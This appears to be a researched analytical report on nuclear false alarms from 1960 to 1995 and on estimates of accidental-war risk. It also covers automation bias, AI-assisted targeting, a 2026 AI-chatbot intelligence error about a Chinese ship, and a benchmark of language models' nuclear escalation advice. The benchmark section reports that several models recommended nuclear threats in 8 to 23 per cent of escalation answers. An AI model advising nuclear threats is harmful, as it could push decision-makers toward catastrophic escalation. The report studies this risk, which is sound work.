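Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later became secretary of defence, tells the most famous story about these alarms in his memoirs. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski by telephone at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm this and to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

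In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call that woke Brzezinski to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, but most of the other evidence fits June. Published accounts generally say the November alarm began at 8.50 a.m. in Colorado, or 10.50 a.m. in Washington, when Brzezinski is unlikely to have been asleep. The June alarm came in the middle of the night. The reported missile numbers also fit June better, since the screens then showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles. Odom also wrote afterwards that he had listened to the Pentagon's conference call on 3 June and found it "eerie".

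Another night call may have added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after one of three west-coast radars reported a missile from a submarine. Odom described the experience to Brzezinski later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The predicted target was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered what to do in the four or five minutes that remained.

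The duty officer considered starting a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and Brown. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. This false alarm cannot have prompted the call in Gates's story, because it involved one apparent missile and Odom had to tell Brzezinski about it afterwards.

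June 1980 is therefore the most likely date, and either Brzezinski or Gates probably added the better-known cause to the story later. But the story is Brzezinski's recollection, which Gates heard from him and published in 1996. Brzezinski's and Brown's memoranda to Carter that week do not mention the call, so the claim that Brzezinski was one minute from waking the president calls for some caution.

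### 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm is much less well documented, and most of what is known about the decisive minutes comes from Stanislav Petrov. He was the duty officer near Moscow at the control centre for Oko, a new satellite system that watched the American missile fields. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

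The satellites looked at the missile fields from a low angle so that the flame of a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. According to Forden, shortly after midnight in Moscow the sun, a satellite and an American missile field lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The date, just after the autumn equinox, fits this explanation. The computer reported one missile and then four more. UPI (2019) identifies them as Minutemen, the main American land-based missile of the time.

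Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. He later admitted that he had not been certain. There is no good evidence that any Soviet nuclear forces moved. Afterwards, Soviet engineers changed the system so that they could check its data against a satellite in a different orbit, where the same reflection would not appear.

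It is unclear whether Petrov's superiors would have launched if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. Blair has called the incident the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and if their own officers had endorsed the warning, they would have had only minutes to decide. But in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could have decided to launch using data from a single system, though the mission had an obvious interest in saying so.

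Podvig's account of Soviet procedure supports the mission on the main point, because even after a preliminary command the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. So Petrov probably prevented a frightening conference of Soviet leaders rather than an immediate launch. The outcome of that conference is much harder to judge, because Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill, and a leader who feared losing his missiles could have ignored the normal procedure.

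### Thule, Moorestown and the Norwegian rocket

The moon alarm of October 1960 came from a new radar at Thule, in Greenland. The officers in charge soon recognised it as false. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States hard to believe. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from as far away as the moon.

On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that the operators had been running a test tape of just such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and had confused the two. There was almost no time to respond, and NORAD learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded.

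This is a rare case of a false alarm during a crisis, the situation that worried Borning. It gives the optimists some support, because nobody retaliated. But the alarm was for a single missile, which was predicted to hit so soon that officers could do little but wait.

In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket launched from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews, and the rocket looked like a missile fired from a submarine. The crews could soon see that it was not heading for Russia. The radars and computers were working properly, so this was a failure of communication between people. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about whether he was considering a launch or dramatising the event.

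False alerts to the public are a different problem. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it. People were terrified, but the message went from a state office to the public, and military screens showed no missile. The same is true when hackers send false warnings through an emergency app. Such a message could make a crisis worse if it caused panic, or if another government saw people taking shelter and thought it was about to be attacked. But officers who checked their own satellites and radars would find nothing to support the warning.

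### How many steps were left

The Missile Attack Conference, which included the president, was the next American level above the Missile Display Conference and the Threat Assessment Conference. The last step was the president's launch order. The Soviet sequence in the table follows Podvig's description, and the 1995 entry is based on the assumption that Russia had kept the same procedure.

| Alarm | Highest stage reached | Steps left, including the launch order |
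|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1980 | No conference | 4: all three conferences and the president's order |
| 6 June 1980 | Missile Display Conference | 3: two conferences and the president's order |
| 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 | Threat Assessment Conference | 2: the Missile Attack Conference and the president's order |
| 26 September 1983 | Satellite control centre | 5: a report of a real attack, a leaders' conference, the preliminary command, nuclear explosions and the launch order |
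| January 1995 | The president, if Yeltsin's account is right | 3: the preliminary command, nuclear explosions and the launch order |

The number of steps left before a launch does not show how likely the launch was, because some steps are much harder than others. Two steps remained in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, but the first required officers to treat the threat as real while their satellites and radars showed nothing, which was very unlikely on a quiet day.

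People could also skip steps. If Gates's story is true, Brzezinski was about to call Carter without waiting for a Missile Attack Conference. The president could legally have ordered a launch during that call, so counting the remaining formal steps would have made a launch seem further off than it was. The count could also make a launch seem closer than it was when time was short. On 3 October 1979 only two steps remained, but a real missile would have landed before officers could complete them.

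The strongest barrier in the Soviet sequence was the wait for explosions, because a false warning cannot produce them. Under the normal procedure, a false alarm could have taken the leaders as far as the preliminary command. If they had decided to launch on warning instead, the 1983 alarm would have been four steps from a launch order. Petrov's report was the first step, and the other three would have depended on a few people making judgments in a very short time.

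## How likely a false alarm is to start a war

No false alarm has led to a launch, so dividing launches by alarms gives a risk of zero, which nobody believes. Analysts have instead tried to estimate how high the risk could be without making the lack of launches surprising, or to split an accidental war into steps and estimate the chance of each. Both methods require them to decide which past alarms were serious enough to count.

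Hart and Goldwater counted the alarms from January 1979 to June 1980. The command posts held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences for harmless detections or changes to the sensors, and another 147 because a detection might have threatened North America. Four alarms went as far as a Threat Assessment Conference and none reached a Missile Attack Conference. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* (1981) gives 148 instead of 147, and five Threat Assessment Conferences instead of four. The fifth may be the alarm of 6 June 1980, which GAO also listed as a Threat Assessment Conference.

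*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives a longer series of NORAD figures. From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 conferences on possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences. The yearly number of possible threats rose from 43 to 255. Marsh attributed this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call a conference, so the rise is poor evidence that the danger was growing.

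### What a record without launches can show

If every alarm has the same chance *p* of leading to a launch, regardless of what happened in the others, the chance that *N* alarms all end without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were large, a long record without a launch would be very unlikely. Statisticians often reject any value of *p* that would have given the actual record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value not rejected is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), known as the 95 per cent upper bound.

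| Alarms counted as tests | *N* | Upper bound on the chance of a launch per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible threats, 1977–83 | 999 | 0.3% |
| Possible threats, January 1979–June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Threat Assessment Conferences, 1977–83 | 6 | 39% |
| Threat Assessment Conferences, January 1979–June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| American Missile Attack Conferences | 0 | No limit |

If we use the Crimson's count of five conferences instead of four, the bound would be 45 per cent. These figures are upper limits, and the true chance could be far lower.

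The larger counts are less reassuring than they look because most of those alarms were easy to dismiss. A thousand of them show that duty officers are good at recognising harmless signals, but they are little help in predicting what a president would do with a warning that the officers believed. The Threat Assessment Conferences were harder tests, though in November 1979 and June 1980 the officers could already see that the sensors had detected nothing. No American president has ever joined a Missile Attack Conference, so the record cannot be used to set an upper limit on the chance that a president would order a launch.

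Counting more alarms does not lower the upper bound on the yearly risk either. The 999 possible threats came over seven years, or about 143 a year. If each had a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a launch, the chance of a launch in a year would be 35 per cent. Treating the seven years as seven trials gives the same figure. Only more years without a launch can lower the bound. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) calculated a bound of 8 per cent a year from the 37 years between 1975 and 2012. Extending the period to 2026 lowers this to about 6 per cent. A risk that high would probably have caused a war within a generation, and showing that the risk is much lower requires some other kind of evidence.

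### Two early models

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled whether officers could resolve an alarm before any missiles arrived. They concluded that in a serious crisis leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they had adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers probably expected to adopt it. Using NORAD's figures, they estimated that under that policy an alarm would be bad enough to trigger an attack about half the time in a lengthy crisis.

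The 50 per cent estimate applies only once a crisis has begun, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur. A leader facing such an alarm might also decide to wait, so the estimate does not give the chance of war.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey. It counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh counted only the alarms that reached a Threat Assessment Conference, which cuts the number from 999 to six.

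She took these six as roughly one a year and concluded that if the United States were willing to launch on a single sensor's warning, the president could face that decision about once a year. Under the two-sensor rule, a second false alarm would have to overlap with the first, still unresolved, for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. For land-based missiles, this means the second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of this is 27 in 525,600, and the average wait for such a coincidence is about 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average wait is 58,400 years.

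The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the two alarms are independent. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from computers that handled data from both kinds of sensor, and one fault in such a computer can produce false warnings that seem to come from both at once. If only one alarm in a thousand were of this kind and fooled everyone, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to less than 1,000. Marsh also wrote that in all six cases the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater's list contradicts this, because in October 1979 a radar was tracking a real piece of rocket, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union had launched missiles. Still, her comparison of the two policies shows how much a second kind of sensor reduces the risk from faults in the sensors themselves.

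### A fault tree for accidental war

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often use a *fault tree*, which begins with the accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. Barrett and colleagues built one for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. On the main path, a serious false alarm occurs, officers report it to the national leader, and the leader launches. On a second path, during a crisis, officers fail to resolve an ordinary alarm in time. A third begins with a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country.

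The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. For each path to war, it multiplies the yearly number of alarms by the chance of each later step, then adds the results to get the total rate of war. For example, if there were one serious alarm a year, officers took one in 40 to the leader, and the leader launched in one out of three of those cases, the rate for that path would be 1 × 1/40 × 1/3, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

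Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* sets out many of the inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | At most one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's figures for 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None or two a year | The same figures |
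| Chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm in calm times | Average of 1 in 3 | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Average of 1 in 2 | No cases |

The last two values come from a statistical rule rather than from studies of leaders. The rule starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. After *n* harmless cases the average falls to 1/(*n* + 2), so a single case lowers it to one third. The rule is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it greatly affects the result. If a leader in calm times would launch on only one convincing false alarm in a hundred, that part of the estimated risk would be about 33 times the true value.

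Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. The median yearly chance of war from a false alarm was 0.9 per cent, and the mean was 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

The model's risk estimate depends heavily on how little is known about how often officers would take a false alarm to the leader. Halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer past alarms also mean fewer harmless cases from which to learn that rate.

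The model may also be wrong to assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones. According to Podvig, the Russian General Staff normally waits for nuclear explosions before a launch. If he is right, the model's estimate of the Russian half of the risk is much too high. On the other hand, the model leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number.

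Comparisons within the model may be more reliable than its totals, since an error in a shared input affects both sides of the comparison. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. It would fall because there would be more time to resolve an alarm. In the model, officers are assumed to need an average of about three and a half minutes to do this, and the chance of an alarm lasting longer than *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). With 20 minutes to decide, about 1 alarm in 300 would still be unresolved, compared with 42 in 100 with three minutes.

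Other estimates are similar, but they include deliberate escalation and conventional wars that turn nuclear, while the fault tree covers only false alarms. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks a detailed study of this kind is promising but needs much more research. His rough figure, which Barrett and colleagues cite, is about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, so his estimate does not independently confirm theirs.

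Later work has not narrowed the range much. RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett compiled 60 historical incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) but chose not to score how close each had come to war.

### Why an alarm in a crisis matters most

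In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises take up an average of about 14 hours a year, or 0.16 per cent of the time, but account for about half of the risk. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

A false alarm is more likely to start a war during a crisis, partly because a leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe a warning of one. The rules may also require less evidence from sensors. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of them were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to complete the warning. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and was prepared to treat an unexplained failure during a crisis as evidence of an attack.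 Russian procedures apparently allow a warning based on radar alone.

A made-up example shows why the average is misleading. Suppose there are 143 alarms a year, fewer than one in 600 of them during a crisis, and each has a one in a million chance of causing a war in calm times and a 1 in 100 chance in a crisis. Crises then account for about 94 per cent of the total risk. The average chance per alarm is about 1 in 60,000, which greatly overstates the danger on an ordinary day and understates it even more in a crisis. If the chance in a crisis were 1 in 2 instead, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.2 to 11 per cent, but the record of calm years would look the same.

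So the 999 alarms of 1977 to 1983 provide little evidence about the largest part of the risk. The best-known American case is the Moorestown false alarm at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. One harmless alarm gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance that a false alarm in a crisis starts a war, and even three would give 63 per cent. Alarms might also become more frequent in a crisis, as forces move and nervous observers report more, but the model treats alarms and crises as unrelated.

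### Whether survivors can trust the record

A more philosophical objection to learning from the absence of war is that if a false alarm had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the harmless ones. Any civilisation that examines its own history will find that it survived, however dangerous that history was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. It argued that people systematically underestimate how often the deadliest disasters occur, because the worst cases leave no observers. The "shadow" is these unobservable histories. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had similarly argued that life's survival for almost four billion years does not by itself show that events able to destroy the Earth are rare.

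In a simple model, a disaster has probability *P* of happening in some period, and observers have probability *Q* of surviving it. Survivors either had no disaster, with probability 1 − *P*, or lived through one, with probability *PQ*. The chance that survivors will find a disaster in their past is therefore *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10, this comes to 1/11, so the disaster is 5.5 times as likely as the survivors' history suggests. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls this ratio the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and past survival seems to be worthless as evidence.

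Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the real rate would produce, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. He shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one disaster, which they survived. They know that *Q* is 1/10 and want to know whether *P* is 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if *P* is 1/11. Given that they survived, finding exactly one disaster is about 3.9 times as likely if *P* is 1/2. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, so the evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. Someone who ignored the danger to observers and treated the disasters like tosses of a biased coin would get the same ratio.

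Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth's history. She has the same facts as the people on Earth and should draw the same conclusion, even though she, unlike them, could have discovered a dead planet.

Thomas admits that one step in his argument is controversial. He relies on the ordinary rule that someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident it will happen, and he applies it even when the event affects how many observers will exist. Some philosophers would instead start with a person who does not yet know which observer he or she is. Other critics reach much the same result as Thomas by different routes. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, concludes that there is no shadow under either of the main theories about reasoning from one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the argument for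 the shadow works only if there are very many inhabited planets and one makes a very particular choice about which observers to count oneself among. Thomas's case seems the stronger one because it explains exactly what the original calculation left out.

Even if the shadow were real, its effect would be small for nuclear war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that such a war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If so, there would probably be survivors to record it. If *P* were 1 per cent and *Q* were 90 per cent, the bias would be a factor of only 1.11.

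The survivors in Thomas's example know how deadly each disaster is and want to know how often disasters happen, whereas NORAD counted the false missile alarms but the chance that one proves fatal is unknown. His main point still applies, because each harmless alarm is some evidence that alarms are seldom fatal, and the upper bound measures how strong that evidence is.

Near misses can therefore correct an exaggerated sense of danger. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcast host Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have put the chance of war at about 25 per cent for many near misses. She then noticed that, if she were right, the absence of war would be surprising. With ten such cases, the chance of avoiding war every time would be under 6 per cent. Either the world was very lucky or, more probably, some of those estimates were too high.

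But near misses are mainly evidence of how often the early steps towards war occur. They are much weaker evidence about the last step, which no leader is known to have taken because of a false alarm. A count of known near misses also omits any that are still secret. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

### Which records would narrow the range

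The American armed forces hold most of the missing data. NORAD has not released its false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use numbers that were already about 30 years old. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had continued to fail after 1980, though without setting off alerts. Researchers could use an up-to-date count to check whether the old rates still apply, especially if it separated computer faults from real objects that the sensors misread.

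How long each alarm lasted may matter more than the number of alarms. The model's formula gives an alarm about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting 32 minutes, yet the conference of 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first warning. Officers had recognised the error within two or three minutes, so it is unclear which duration to use. The command posts' logs could show when officers stopped believing each warning and when they stopped acting on it. They could also show which alarms occurred during crises and whether officers treated those differently.

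Barrett and colleagues had no equivalent records for Russia's system, so they used American rates for both countries. Russia's Ministry of Defence would have to supply those records.

Neither country can know in advance how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm in a crisis. If governments released records of exercises with real leaders, they would help a little, but leaders may choose differently when they know the attack is simulated.

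## Whether human decision-makers catch computer errors

People recognised every known false alarm of a missile attack before it led to a launch, usually by comparing the computer's report with other evidence, such as raw sensor data or another command post's screen. Many governments now promise to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must decide before the system can act. This protects against a computer error only if the person notices the error and has the time and authority to respond.

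### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to miss what it does not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, someone acts on the machine's wrong advice. The duty controller who sent the bomber crews to their aircraft on 3 June 1980 made an error of commission, although the rules at the time allowed it.

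People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which they reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

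Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The officers of 1980 had plenty of practice in doubting their screens, but if this finding holds for missile warning, people would supervise a more reliable computer less attentively.

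### Experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

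In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI program, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and it was right or wrong at random. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

How readily participants followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Among those with the least background in it, 20 per cent changed their answers. The share peaked at 25 per cent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident, so that they trust AI too much, while beginners are wary of it and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

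The curve shows who defers to a machine more clearly than it shows who defers too much, because these percentages count people who changed their answers to follow good advice as well as bad. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is mostly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases, about half as often as the civilians, who did so in 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio. The cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while the civilians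 hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, though they accept that they cannot prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they needed advice less. The cadets were also volunteers from a course, took the test three years after the civilians, and had not yet served as officers.

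About half of the advice in these experiments was wrong, whereas a missile-warning computer is right nearly all the time in routine use, which by Lyell and Coiera's finding would make its operators more trusting. But the participants worked alone, while the officers of 1980 could telephone another command post and learn that its staff were seeing something else.

### Seconds to overrule the machine

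During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly planes. In March one hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and in April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The computers had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Patriot crews can overrule the computer, but a crew that believes a missile is diving at its position has at most a minute to do so, and perhaps only seconds. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for recognising friendly aircraft both failed, and crews usually relied on the automatic settings. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise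 threats rather than false alarms.

The president's position is safer in one respect, because no American nuclear missile can launch without a presidential order. A president who is confused or unconvinced can prevent a launch by doing nothing, whereas a battery on automatic settings fires unless someone intervenes. Some steps in the nuclear alarms also went ahead unless someone stopped them. In June 1980, bomber crews went to their aircraft as a matter of routine, and someone had to decide to call them back.

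Newer software gives people more targets to check in the same time. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI system called Maven to find and select targets, matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. American forces used Maven to help strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the likely cause was outdated data fed into the system. A person might have made the same mistake with the same data, but a staff of 2,000 would have had more chances than a staff of 20 to notice it.

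Sources sometimes disagree about how little people check a computer's output. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the error rate resulted from the commanders' policy, and more careful operators would not have changed it.

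### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American armed forces wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the error for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI rewrite the answer as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis. Armed personnel prepared to board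 the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials stopped the operation after examining the underlying intelligence more closely.

People both missed the error and later caught it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, a clear error of commission, and colleagues accepted the report. Somebody then checked the evidence, much as officers did in 1979 when they compared NORAD's display with satellite data. The people handling the chatbot's answer had more time than a president would have in a missile alarm, but they found the mistake only after aircraft were in the air.

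Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies war games at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the sources.

Much about the episode remains unknown. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It is unclear how the analyst used the chatbot and who found the mistake. Schuler credits officials who examined the intelligence, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* seems to credit an analyst at Special Operations Command. One source said the report "almost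 started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and a boarding would still have been several steps from a war between the United States and China, and further still from a nuclear one.

The episode matters for nuclear warning because, according to Blair, NORAD needed two sources for a high-confidence warning and could count intelligence about an enemy's intentions as one of them. A false report written with AI could supply that intelligence.

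The armed forces had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Schuler's summary of CNN's findings. A strategy announced in January 2026 is meant to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff at every classification level. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

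### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

The Pentagon's plan for connecting its command systems, published in 2022, has three parts: sense, make sense and act. AI is central to "make sense", in which software organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). This puts AI close to nuclear decisions, but does not show that it will assess missile warnings or recommend launches. China's research on merging data from many sensors suggests a similar trend.

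AI could plausibly reduce false alarms. A program trained on thousands of satellite images might recognise sunlight on clouds faster than a tired officer. It could compare every warning with every sensor at once and flag a mismatch, such as a screen showing 2,020 missiles when satellites had detected none. Faster analysis could also leave a president more time to think. Computers are sometimes right when their crews are wrong, as happened on the Vincennes.

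But AI also brings new ways to fail. Kahn and colleagues point out that its errors often look plausible, whereas officers recognised the 1980 fault partly because the digits were random. No program can learn from real nuclear attacks on a country with missile warning, because there have been none. A program that learned to dismiss false alarms might also dismiss a real attack. Merging radar and infrared data into one assessment would create a new common-mode failure.

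Even a good filter might make officers too trusting. Suppose a warning system produces 143 possible threats a year, the average at NORAD from 1977 to 1983. If all of them are false and a program discards 99 per cent, only one or two a year would reach the officers. The risk of a mistaken launch would fall to a hundredth of its old level if officers were no more likely than before to believe each one, but it would not fall at all if they became a hundred times as likely to. In general, a filter that removes a share *r* of false alarms loses its benefit if officers become 1/(1 − *r*) times as likely to believe each remaining one, which is ten times for a filter that removes 90 per cent.

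Nobody has measured this effect for missile warning. But the remaining false alarms would be those the program had failed to filter out, so they would probably be harder than average for people to recognise too, and the officers would have much less practice. Designers could reduce the problem by still showing officers the discarded alarms, or by adding realistic false alarms to their training.

### Language models in simulated crises

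Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could also influence nuclear decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models answer questions on nuclear policy. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict in which a nuclear-armed state must choose how far to escalate. The model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

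Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Anthropic's Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up between 8 per cent of answers, for the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE, and 23 per cent, for GLM, another Chinese model. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent when they were advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when they were advising the United States.

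The same model often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts that drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
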